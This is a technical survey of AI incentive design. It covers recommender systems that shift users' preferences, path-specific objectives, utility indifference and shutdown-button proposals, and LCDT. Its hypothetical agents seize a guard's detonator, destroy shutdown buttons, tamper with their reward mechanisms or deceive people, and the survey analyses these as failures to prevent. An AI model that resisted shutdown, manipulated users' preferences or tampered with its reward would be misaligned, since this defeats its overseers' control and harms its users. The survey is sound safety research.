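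Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, pointed out that this redesign assumes an accurate model of each user's original opinions. One person's click history is rarely enough to build such a model, so a real recommender pools the clicks of many people and groups users with similar interests. The pooled data include clicks from people whom the recommender has been influencing for months, so it is hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

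If engineers refit the model every week, updating a user's "original" opinions from that user's latest clicks, the diagram gains an arrow from the influenced opinions to the model behind next week's score. This restores a path from this week's posts through the user's opinions to that score. An agent that optimises only the current week's score cannot benefit from this path, but one trained on results over a longer period can.

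### The sword and the mace

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected that the redesign can fail even if its designers have removed the arrow they meant to. Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. A program picks each new player's first opponent and is scored on how much the player then spends. It can match the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, a trick that Armstrong and Gorman take from a patent. The newcomer loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it.

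To remove the program's incentive to change how newcomers rank the weapons, the designers score each match by the purchase predicted for a player who still has their original ranking, everything else being equal. Armstrong and Gorman object to "everything else being equal", which they compare to a partial derivative that has no meaning until we know which other variables stay fixed. A match also changes what the newcomer knows about playing the game, and the redesign leaves that change in place.

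In the first version of the example, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword, and a flashy sword with flames, sound effects and a much higher price. The two swords are equally useful, and the newcomer knows this at first. Suppose the longsword costs $5 and the flashy sword $20. An opponent with a longsword teaches the newcomer that a sword is useful without changing how the newcomer ranks the two swords, so the newcomer buys the cheaper one. An opponent with the flashy sword teaches the same lesson but also makes the newcomer overrate that sword and pay $20 for it. A program that maximises actual spending therefore picks the opponent with the flashy sword.

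The redesign works in this case. With the original ranking restored, the newcomer learns the same lesson from either opponent and considers the swords equal. The predicted purchase is $5 either way, so the program neither gains nor loses by using the trick. If it breaks ties at random, about half of all newcomers will still meet the flashy opponent.

In the second version, a flaming mace replaces the flashy sword. It costs $20 and is as useful as the longsword, but players handle it differently. A newcomer who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one and also comes to overrate it, so skill and ranking change together. To score the mace opponent, the program has to predict what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, but no such player exists in the example.

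| Opponent's weapon | Newcomer's skill | Newcomer's ranking | In the data? | Price if ranking decides | Price if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | original | yes | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | mace | changed | yes | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | mace | original | never | $5 | $20 |

The last two columns represent two theories of why people buy maces: they overrate the mace, or they have learned to use it. Both theories fit every recorded purchase perfectly. A million more matches would not show which is right, because each would repeat one of the first two rows.

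The program's behaviour depends on which theory its predictor has learned. If the predictor relies on ranking, both opponents score $5 and the redesign works as intended. If it relies on skill, the mace opponent scores $20, and the program matches every newcomer with a mace opponent and the newcomer loses, as before the redesign. Deleting the arrow then makes no difference, because skill serves as a stand-in for ranking.

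Armstrong and Gorman argue that this is the usual outcome. Even if the program receives no information about rankings, it will still find that the manipulative match leaves players with typical kinds of knowledge, and that players with such knowledge spend more. If we then add the rankings to the data and reset them to their original values, the correlation may weaken, but in general it will not vanish. A learned predictor will therefore tend to favour the actions that were best before the redesign.

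The missing row may also contain only a few cases instead of none, which causes a different problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks without noticing how powerful the weapons are. Suppose that 10,000 newcomers lose to a mace and only five keep their original ranking. Four of the five are such artists and buy the mace, and the fifth buys the longsword. The predictor then expects an average purchase of $17 for the missing row, and the program treats all newcomers as if they were like the four artists.

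Carey and colleagues also warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. In the panda example, users who become fans might also learn the names of famous pandas. If the predictor uses familiarity with those names, it can score later panda posts highly even after someone has reset the user's opinion to its original value.

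### Side effects and further channels

Everitt's group agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to, and changed its terminology. The 2021 paper replaced the 2020 paper's term "control incentive" with "*instrumental* control incentive", to separate control as a means from influence as a side effect. It also states that there may be no such incentive even when every optimal policy affects a variable in a particular way.

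Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) later added the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable either as a means or as a side effect. The indifferent recommender that shows dog posts has an impact incentive, but no instrumental control incentive, on the user's view of dogs in city flats. Whether such an effect is harmless depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

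Armstrong replied that the problem is more serious than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The mace example supports him. The program that relies on skill has no instrumental control incentive on rankings, but it picks exactly the opponent who changes rankings in the way that sells maces, and the newcomer still spends $20. Dog posts, by contrast, change a view unrelated to clicks, so nothing steers the change in a profitable direction.

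The path criterion does give a warning if the diagram includes skill, because a path then runs from the choice of opponent through skill to the predicted purchase, and the diagram admits an incentive on skill. Designers who drew a single arrow from opponent to purchase would miss this incentive. Holtman notes that a modeller can replace an arrow with a path through a new node, or the reverse, without changing the model's predictions. The number of nodes is therefore a choice about how much detail to show, and a diagram with no incentive on any variable it includes can still have one on a variable that an arrow leaves out.

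Holtman's own answer was that if resetting rankings is not enough, designers can also reset skill and score each opponent by the purchases of a player with the original ranking and skill. This also makes prediction easier, because players have that combination before their first match. He thought it helped somewhat with the rare cases too.

Each extension has a drawback. If newcomers buy a first weapon only after a match has taught them that weapons matter, a player who has learned nothing will buy nothing. Teaching useful skills then no longer raises an opponent's score. Other channels also remain, and Holtman gives the example of an opponent who is sure to win and takes everything the newcomer owns, so that the newcomer has to buy replacements. If those cost $8 and all other matches score nothing, the program picks this opponent until the designers find this channel too. The more channels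 they treat, the less able the program is to raise real spending. Holtman observes that in practice it would be simpler to choose opponents at random. He also prefers to say that such designs *suppress* an incentive, because "remove" suggests that no other route is left.

### Where the redesign still works

The theorem still holds in the mace example, because the agent's influence on a variable contributes nothing to the score if no path leads from that variable to the score. But the objection does refute the assumption that an agent with no incentive to influence people's preferences will behave differently from one that has such an incentive. To ensure that it does, the score must also exclude everything that changes along with preferences and helps to predict the same behaviour. This is hard, since a person's skills, habits, vocabulary and friends all tend to change with their tastes.

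Designers can sometimes meet this requirement through their choice of training data. A click predictor trained on single-post data never has to predict what a panda fan with a non-fan's opinions would click. It learns only from people who have seen no earlier post, so no correlated variable can raise its click prediction for panda posts.

This works because a cat post can please users as they already are. In the game, however, the choice of opponent affects spending mainly by changing what the newcomer knows and wants, so a score that excludes all such changes is almost the same for every opponent. The redesign therefore suits systems that serve existing tastes much better than systems that work by teaching or persuading.

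Even a recommender loses useful information if it learns only from single-post data. Suppose that users click a single cat post with probability 0.5, but click the fifth in a row with probability 0.2 because they are bored. A good recommender would vary its posts, but single-post data don't record boredom, and data from longer sessions record it together with changes of taste. To use the data on boredom and exclude the changes of taste, designers would have to separate the two, which is the same problem as separating skill from ranking.

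Experiments can sometimes help. The game company could teach a random group of newcomers to use a mace in a practice room, without an opponent who makes it look powerful. If these players keep their original ranking and buy longswords, the company has filled in the missing row of the table and knows that skill does not lead players to buy maces. But skill and ranking may be hard to change separately, because both partly consist of the player's judgements about swords and maces.

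A more powerful search makes any remaining error matter more. Suppose the predictor confuses skill with ranking for one weapon in a hundred. A program choosing between two opponents will usually not encounter the error, but a program choosing among a thousand differently armed opponents will find about ten with falsely high scores and pick one of those. The panda example avoided this problem because its score was exact. With a learned score, the separation weakens as the search gets stronger, even though the designers' diagram hasn't changed.

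## Objectives that count only some causal paths

Scoring posts by a user's original opinions protects only those opinions, and only from systems that recommend posts. Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea to any part of the world that designers want an agent to leave out of its plans, and to plans with many steps. They sort an action's effects by causal path and train the agent on a path-specific objective, a score that counts only the effects along some of those paths.

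### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part, for which designers can write an ordinary reward, and a delicate part. They call the delicate part *subtle*, because a reward for it is hard to write, and *manipulable*, because deliberate action can easily harm it. For example, the developers of a recommender may know exactly what price to put on the bandwidth its videos consume, but not which tastes its users should have.

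A state can be subtle even if everyone agrees on what it should be. If the delicate state is the program that computes the agent's reward, designers can't enforce a penalty for altering it, because the altered program may no longer impose the penalty. Sometimes the law forbids rewarding an agent for reaching the desired state. For example, a trading firm may know which price it wants for an asset, but a program that pushes the price there may be committing market manipulation. Designers may also leave a state out of the objective to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

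We can't tell from either property what happens when an agent affects the state without trying to. The state also has to be stable under this undirected influence. Farquhar and colleagues compare stability and resistance to manipulation with safety and security in computing. A website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. Requiring a secret password prevents both. Path-specific objectives suit states that resemble the first website, because they remove the agent's incentive to manipulate the state but don't prevent accidental changes to it.

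One harmful accident shows that a state is unstable, but no number of harmless ones proves that it is stable. A manipulable state also can't be stable under every possible behaviour, since some behaviour harms it. Designers therefore have to ask what an agent without the incentive would do in practice. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think stability is plausible for political beliefs and for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward.

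### Ice cream by the river

Their first test is a small puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way is open but slow. The short way is fast, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three possible actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
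| Take the long way | reward 1, and the task ends | reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues grade the result by subtracting 11 for pushing someone into the river, which leaves −1. The agent never receives this grade during training. The designers could add the penalty to the reward in a puzzle this simple, but the example represents cases where they can't specify the penalty.

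The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because in that calculation the person still blocks the short way. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it and earns a grade of 1. The agent's model can still forecast that barging would clear the path and earn a grade of 10, but the agent doesn't use that forecast when it compares plans.

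If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because its calculation starts from the person's current position and the short way now scores 10. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that acts at random with 10% probability at each step. It sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short way. Its average return was 1.43 and its average grade 0.9, which implies that it pushed the person in about 5% of the time. If it had kept to the long way after such accidents, its grade would have been about 0.5.

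Farquhar and colleagues say that this flexibility is what we want in many cases. One uncomfortable result is that the agent walks past someone in the water. Rewarding it for getting the person back onto the bank would not change that, because the score is calculated as if the agent's actions did not affect the person's position.

A small change to the puzzle shows why stability matters. Suppose the agent could also ride past the person on a bicycle, which would bring a reward of 2 but always knock the person into the river. With the person's position held fixed, this plan scores 2, more than the long way, so the agent chooses it. The agent has no incentive to cause the fall, because it gains nothing from it, but it still knocks the person into the river and gets a grade of −9.

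### The score and the proof

Let *a* be an action that the agent is considering, and let *ā* be a default action that the designers have chosen for comparison. Let *Z*(*ā*) be the values that the delicate variables would take under the default. The agent ranks actions by

- E[U(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))],

the expected return if the agent chooses *a* but the delicate variables develop as they would have under *ā*. The test for an instrumental control incentive makes the same swap to find a motive, whereas the path-specific objective builds the swap into the score.

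Everitt and colleagues suggest picturing an agent with two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through a particular variable and one that affects it in every other way. A path-specific objective fixes the first copy at the default and lets the agent choose only the second.

The term "path-specific" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defined the effect of an action along chosen arrows of a causal graph. Here that effect is E[U(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))] − E[U(*ā*, *Z*(*ā*))]. The second term is the same for every *a*, so dropping it does not change the ranking of actions.

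To prove that an agent trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables, Farquhar and colleagues start with a diagram of the whole task. At each step, the action, the robust state and the delicate state can all influence the next robust state, the next delicate state and the reward. They then assume that all later actions follow the policy the agent currently expects to follow, which leaves a single decision to analyse.

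1. Delete every arrow from an action to a later delicate state, and every arrow from a robust state to a later delicate state. Deleting only the first set would leave a detour: a recommender could keep a user online until late at night, and the late nights could then change the user's tastes.
2. The only arrows that still lead into a delicate state come from earlier delicate states, so no path runs from the agent's decision to any of them.
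3. By the path criterion, the edited diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate states.
4. Wherever a formula in the edited diagram needs a delicate variable, give it the value from *Z*(*ā*). The expected return in this diagram is then exactly the agent's score.
5. An agent that is optimal for the score is therefore optimal in the edited diagram, and its incentives are the ones found there.

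Intention disappears along with the incentive, because Ward and colleagues found that it requires the same kind of path.

The result applies only to agents that are optimal for this score, not to a system that training has left with some other goal. It also depends on which variables designers treat as delicate and which as robust. If they treat a player's ranking of weapons as delicate and the player's skills as robust, skill can stand in for ranking, as it did in the mace example. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that deciding which are delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

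### Where the default values come from

Designers have to supply *Z*(*ā*), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The most principled is to choose a policy the designers trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. This requires a simulator good enough to show what would have happened to the user under a different recommender. Without one, designers can write a rule for how the state tends to drift by itself, if they know enough about that drift. The simplest option is to hold the state at a recorded value, but this works only if designers can measure the state, which is hard for something like a belief, and expect it to change little.

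The choice can alter what the agent does. Suppose an app shows the user one post today and one tomorrow. As before, the user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5 and a first panda post with probability 0.4, and anyone who clicks a panda becomes a fan who clicks every later one. Today the app does best to show a cat. The score of a panda tomorrow depends on the opinion that the designers fill in:

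- If they hold the opinion at today's value, tomorrow's panda scores 0.4.
- If they assume that one user in ten takes to pandas overnight without any help, it scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.
- If their trusted policy picks cats and pandas at random, today's post creates a fan with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and tomorrow's panda scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Only the random policy raises the panda's click probability above the cat's 0.5. The app would then plan to show a panda tomorrow because a different recommender might have made the user a panda fan. But the real user will have seen a cat today and will click the panda with probability only 0.4. The app can avoid this error by starting each decision from the user's current state, as the formulas of Farquhar and colleagues do. If it measures the user's opinion again tomorrow morning, it will find that the user is not a fan and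 show a cat.

The values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. They also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual guarantees that training will settle on a good policy would then no longer apply. A company would break this second rule if it estimated "natural" drift from its own recommender's latest logs.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

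Several older safety proposals fit the same pattern. Most of them address reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by altering the mechanism that computes it. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, these proposals treat that mechanism as the delicate state and differ in what they substitute for it.

| Proposal | Delicate part of the world | What the score uses instead of the agent's real effect |
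|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | the process that produces rewards | feedback on a second action, drawn separately from the same policy |
| Counterfactual reward functions | the reward function | the reward function that a default policy would have led to |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | the process that learns a reward | what that process would have learned if the agent had not acted |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | the reward function | today's reward function, frozen |
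| Frozen preference model | the user's preferences | the preferences at the start, frozen |
| Context swapping | the users and their tastes | users from another copy of the environment |
| Ignoring one channel | any part the designers choose | the values expected under some natural decision |

Context swapping fits least well because it weakens the incentive to influence users' preferences but doesn't remove it. Each system still returns to the same users after a fixed number of steps.

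Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these proposals also need stability, a requirement that earlier work had not acknowledged. Stability is easier to achieve for a reward function than for a person's tastes, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite a protected file by accident, while a recommender affects tastes with every post it shows.

The agents in *MONA* optimise only the current step, but they can still gain by changing a user's mind with a single message that wins immediate approval. A path-specific objective would remove that incentive, provided the designers had listed the user's opinions as delicate. The agent could still plan far ahead in other respects.

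### Why experiments cannot measure the score

For most plans, no experiment can measure a path-specific score, however many users take part. This is because some variables affect the return both through the delicate state and through other paths.

Suppose an app shows each user either a cat post or a panda post, and each post keeps half the users who see it online past midnight. Users who stay that late acquire a taste for shopping videos, and the designers regard this taste as delicate. Users who stay late and have the taste click four shopping videos, and everyone else clicks none. To score the panda post against the cat post as the default, the designers need to predict how many videos a user would click if they stayed online as late as the panda post would keep them but had whatever taste for shopping videos the cat post would have given them.

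The answer depends on which users stay late for which post. If the same half of users stay up late whichever post they see, that half has both the late night and the taste, and the panda post scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. If one half stays up only for the cat post and the other half only for the panda post, nobody has both, and the score is 0. A randomised trial cannot distinguish these cases, because in both of them half of each trial group stays late, acquires the taste and clicks four videos. Each user sees only one post, so the trial cannot show what the same user would have done that evening after seeing the other.

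Statisticians call a variable like staying late a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take one value for cats and a conflicting value for pandas in the same calculation. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that in a causal graph without hidden variables, data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), a recanting witness prevents data from determining the effect even in models that assume independent chance terms for all variables. In the diagram of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness, since it affects later rewards both directly and through the later delicate state. Effects completed within one step are an exception, because the robust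 state has not yet changed the delicate one.

Recent statistical work has not removed the obstacle. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects of this kind as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions about how the data arise. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out assumptions that make a related effect measurable, including that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. A similar assumption would settle the shopping example. If staying up for cats were independent of staying up for pandas, a quarter of users would do both and the score would be 1, but no trial could confirm the assumption.

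A simulator avoids the problem because its programmers wrote the rules. They can show a simulated user the cat post and record the resulting taste. Then they can rerun the same user, with the same random numbers, on the panda post and replace the new taste with the recorded one. This gives the exact score for simulated users. The score is right for real users only if the programmers correctly guessed whether those users are night owls or animal lovers, which the trial could not reveal.

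Farquhar and colleagues note that their approximations remove the incentive even when the estimates are inaccurate, because no approximation contains a path from the action to the delicate state. Inaccurate estimates can still make the agent choose badly or cause more side effects.

### A simulated recommender

For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, the program draws 10 users, and small neural networks choose an article for each. The user clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article. A click makes users of that type more loyal, so they return more often. Every article also makes users slightly more interested in its type.

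Each network learns to predict what users will click. Every ten steps, a second process replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best. This outer loop can favour a network because it has made its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They altered the score that decides which networks the outer loop copies. One version used the interests users had at the start. Another used the interests users would have developed under a recommender that picks articles at random. A third assumed that each user's interest in their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step.

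Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift of users' interests away from their starting point, and the version with the random baseline policy did slightly better than the other two. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before. As intended, loyalty changed at about the same rate as without the method. Training took less than 15% longer.

The drift slowed but did not stop. Even a recommender that chose every article at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows users their favourite type, whereas a random one shows it about one time in ten. A network that predicts tastes well can therefore change them even without an incentive to do so. The interests of these simulated users are not stable, and removing the incentive does not protect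 them.

The comparison with context swapping supports this. Context swapping moves the networks between groups of users, so that each network has less chance to benefit from the changes it causes. It reduced drift at first, apparently because the constant moves slowed learning. But the variety of users also kept the networks from fitting one group too closely, so their accuracy improved, and drift eventually increased with it. Any technique that improves a recommender's predictions could have the same effect in this simulation, so stronger optimisation can change users more even if the score gives that change no weight.

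The experiment tested the method under favourable conditions. Farquhar and colleagues knew exactly how interests developed because the simulation's rules specified it, and each network had a single layer of 100 units. A stronger system that searched against a learned model of real users would exploit errors in that model much more. The experiment also had no equivalent of the penalty of 11 for pushing someone into the river. Farquhar and colleagues say they could not grade the final interests because they do not know which changes in users' preferences would be desirable.

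Ward, Everitt and colleagues, from the same research group, later acknowledged the weakness the simulation had exposed. They wrote in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers and filter bubbles, where recommendations and tastes reinforce each other. Penalising changes in preferences could limit these loops, but it would also give the agent a reason to keep the user from developing new interests. They left it to further work to determine how much path-specific objectives reduce manipulation in practice.

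### The reluctant poet

The choice of default also determines which version of a person the agent serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences change. Two of them correspond to different defaults for the delicate state. One judges everything by the person's initial preferences. The other uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, and the paper places the proposal of Farquhar and colleagues under this objective.

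Holding preferences at their starting value can keep a person from moving away from them. In one example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that has learned to give the answers he approved of at the start. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that time, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. In another example, Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the system records his preferences, and he values each piece of conspiracy content at 100. If he later changes his mind by chance, the system still values each further piece at 100 and draws him back to the theories. Recording his preferences again would help if the system did so while he was sceptical, but once it has drawn him back, a new recording will show that he wants more.

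Scoring an assistant by the preferences a person would have had without it allows for natural preference change, but gives a troubling result in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Without the assistant, he never pursues this ambition but keeps it. The assistant could motivate him to start, but if he becomes a poet he will hate the life and value each further step of it at −10. Under the preferences he would have had without the assistant, the best plan is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him. Freezing his preferences at the start gives the same answer. The assistant can forecast that he will come to hate writing, but that change does not affect its score.

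Carroll and colleagues say that such objectives can still create incentives for influence. This is compatible with the proof that there is no instrumental control incentive, because the two claims use different definitions. For Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, even as a side effect. Derek's aversion to poetry is a side effect, since the assistant gains nothing from it, so the proof holds even though Derek is miserable.

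Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that addresses side effects directly. It allows only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the rule selects only the policy of doing nothing.

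## Decision rules that treat other people's responses as fixed

A path-specific objective protects only the variables its designers list, and it needs a default value for each. Other designs put the separation in the agent's decision rule, the procedure that turns forecasts into a choice. The agent accurately models how people will respond to it, but when it compares its options, it treats some or all of those responses as if they would be the same whatever it did. Much of this work began with one response, a person's decision to switch the agent off.

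### Making a shutdown neither good nor bad

An agent whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. It would then gain nothing by seizing the detonator, and doing so would only complicate its plans.

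Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this idea in an agent that acts once, sees whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. Let *a* be the first action, U_N the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent receives

- U_N if there is no press;
- U_S + *f*(*a*) if there is one, where *f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*].

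The first term of *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses the first action with the highest E[U_N | no press; *a*]. It acts like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press the button, but it still shuts down if somebody does.

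The weakness is in the condition "no press". Suppose a coin is about to land, and heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. No press then implies heads, so this plan scores 10 and the agent builds the arm. The correction therefore gives the agent a reason to cause a press, which it was supposed to prevent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a similar fault in a rule that fixes the probability of a press at 25%. An agent with that rule could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and calculate that the ticket has a 75% chance of winning.

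### Ignoring the effect through one channel

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might avoid this fault. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor devised a rule of that kind, which Taylor set out in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let *A* be the agent's action, *B* the variable whose influence the agent should ignore (such as whether someone presses the button), and *C* the outcome that determines its utility. A strategy *d* gives each action a probability. The score of an alternative strategy *d*′ against *d* is

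- V(*d*′; *d*) = E[U(*C*)], with *A* ∼ *d*, *A*′ ∼ *d*′, *B* ∼ P(*B* | do(*A*)) and *C* ∼ P(*C* | do(*A*′), do(*B*)).

Here "∼" means "drawn at random from", and "do" marks an intervention. The current strategy *d* produces *B*. The agent then works out what an alternative strategy *d*′ would achieve if *B* stayed the same. The strategy *d* is optimal if no alternative would score higher with that same *B*.

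A solution therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that *d* must be the best strategy given the *B* that *d* itself produces. Path-specific objectives avoid this circle because their default comes from outside the agent. A mathematical result, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that at least one solution exists, but it may be a random mixture of actions. Taylor's first example has four options:

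| Option | Does a press follow? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

The solution is for the agent to make ten paperclips half the time and shut down at once the other half. The chance that somebody presses the button is then one half, and both options score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. No single option is a solution. If the agent always makes ten paperclips, somebody always presses the button, and given that, the agent would do better to shut down. If it always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it would do better to make ten paperclips.

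The agent leaves the button alone, as its designers wanted. But its actual utility is always 0, because the button is pressed whenever the agent makes paperclips and never when it shuts down. The score of 5 comes entirely from combinations of action and response that do not occur.

In the cat and panda example, the same rule has more than one solution. Let *B* be whether the user is a panda fan, and suppose that a fan clicks all five panda posts. If the recommender always shows cats, nobody becomes a fan. Five cats then score 0.97 and five pandas 0.66, so showing cats is optimal. If the recommender always shows pandas, 40% of users become fans, and five pandas score 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.66, or about 2.4. Cats still score 0.97, so showing pandas is optimal too. The recommender doesn't count a change of opinion in favour of a plan in either case. But if it starts out showing pandas, showing them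 remains optimal, so it keeps turning users into fans.

### Ten steps and a shutdown button

Taylor's second example has ten steps. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, press the shutdown button, destroy the button, or shut down for good. A person presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent's utility is the number of steps it spends shut down if the button is pressed, and the number of paperclips otherwise.

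Taylor first suggested making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, which scores 5. In the discussion, readers found a better response to that strategy. The agent could make eight paperclips, look at the button, stop if someone has pressed it, and otherwise continue to ten. This scores 6, so Taylor's mixture is not a fixed point.

To find one, let *p* be the chance of a press. A plan to make *n* paperclips and then stop, with *n* no higher than 8, scores *n*(1 − *p*) + (10 − *n*)*p*, so stopping at once scores 10*p*. A plan to make ten unless a press comes first scores 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*, because after a press the agent spends the last two steps shut down. If *p* is low, the plan for ten scores higher, but it makes a press certain. If *p* is high, stopping at once scores higher, but then nobody presses the button. The two plans score the same when 10*p* =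 10 − 8*p*, or *p* = 5/9. The agent therefore sets out to make ten with probability 5/9 and stops at once with probability 4/9.

| Plan | Score when *p* = 5/9 | Real utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 5.56 | 0 |
| Make ten unless a press comes first | 5.56 | 2 |
| Make seven, then stop | 4.78 | 7 |
| Destroy the button, then make nine | 4.00 | 9 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5.00 | 9 |

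The agent's mixture has a real expected utility of 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 0 = 10/9, or about 1.1, whereas making seven paperclips would give a utility of 7.

The agent can't choose seven, because the only reason to stop there is that an eighth paperclip makes people press the button. If it always made seven, *p* would be 0 and a plan for ten would score 10. Whether this is a defect depends on why people press the button at eight. If eight paperclips are all they need, an agent that makes seven is behaving sensibly. If the eighth shows them that something has gone wrong, an agent that stops at seven is avoiding their control, and it is good that the rule removes its reason for doing so. In both cases, the agent gives up most of the achievable utility and decides at random whether to work at all.

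### Evidence that the agent also ignores

Readers raised another objection with a game in which the agent has no influence on the button. A fair coin is flipped, and someone later presses the button if and only if it landed heads. After seeing the coin, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if a press follows, a staple is worth 2 if none does, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The sensible strategy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 on average.

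Under Olah and Taylor's rule, the agent draws *B* independently of everything it has observed. It therefore puts the chance of a press at one half even when it can see that the coin landed heads. Always making a paperclip scores 1.5 and always making a staple scores 1, so the agent makes a paperclip every time and averages 1.5 instead of 2.5.

One reply was that this is correct behaviour. The coin matters only because of its effect on the button, so an agent that ignores the button should also ignore the coin. But if an agent sees its operators walking towards the button, designers usually want it to conclude that its goal may be wrong and begin a safe shutdown, without trying to hurry or delay them. In the terms of causal influence diagrams, they want a response incentive without a control incentive, and this rule removes both.

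*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the requirement that agents should not try to prevent shutdown requests, but drops the matching requirement that they should not try to cause such requests. An agent may do well to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes a simpler alternative, in which the agent optimises one strategy and takes the probabilities for *B* from a second, fixed strategy. This removes the circularity, but the fixed strategy may be a poor guide to what the agent does. If the fixed strategy consists of random actions that would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent will be certain that no press is coming and will spend nothing on checking. According to a later comment, such an agent can also exploit the button, as in the lottery example.

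Olah and Taylor's rule blocks the lottery trick by intervening on *B*, so the agent gains nothing by tying the button to the ticket. But Arbital reports a suspicion that the agent would misbehave, because the agent can assign a very low probability to the world it is actually in. The coin game is a mild case of this, since an agent that has seen heads should be certain of a press but plans as if there were an even chance of no press.

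### Cutting the link to every other decision-maker

Hubinger and Shimi (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposed a rule under which an agent gives no weight to its effect on the decisions of any other decision-maker, instead of ignoring its effect on one chosen variable. They wanted to rule out deception but had no exact definition of it, so they looked for a broader property. This one excludes deception because an agent that gives no weight to its effect on anyone's decisions has no reason to mislead them.

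LCDT is short for "lonely causal decision theory". In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent picks the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. An LCDT agent does the same after editing its causal graph:

1. It finds every path from its present decision to someone else's decision or to a later decision of its own.
2. It cuts the last arrow on each of these paths.
3. It fills the gap with a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for what it will do now. The other decision-makers respond to this prior instead of to the agent's actual choice.
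4. It chooses the best action in the edited graph.

The agent treats people's responses as fixed only when it chooses an action. Between decisions, it can maintain and improve an accurate model of how people react to it.

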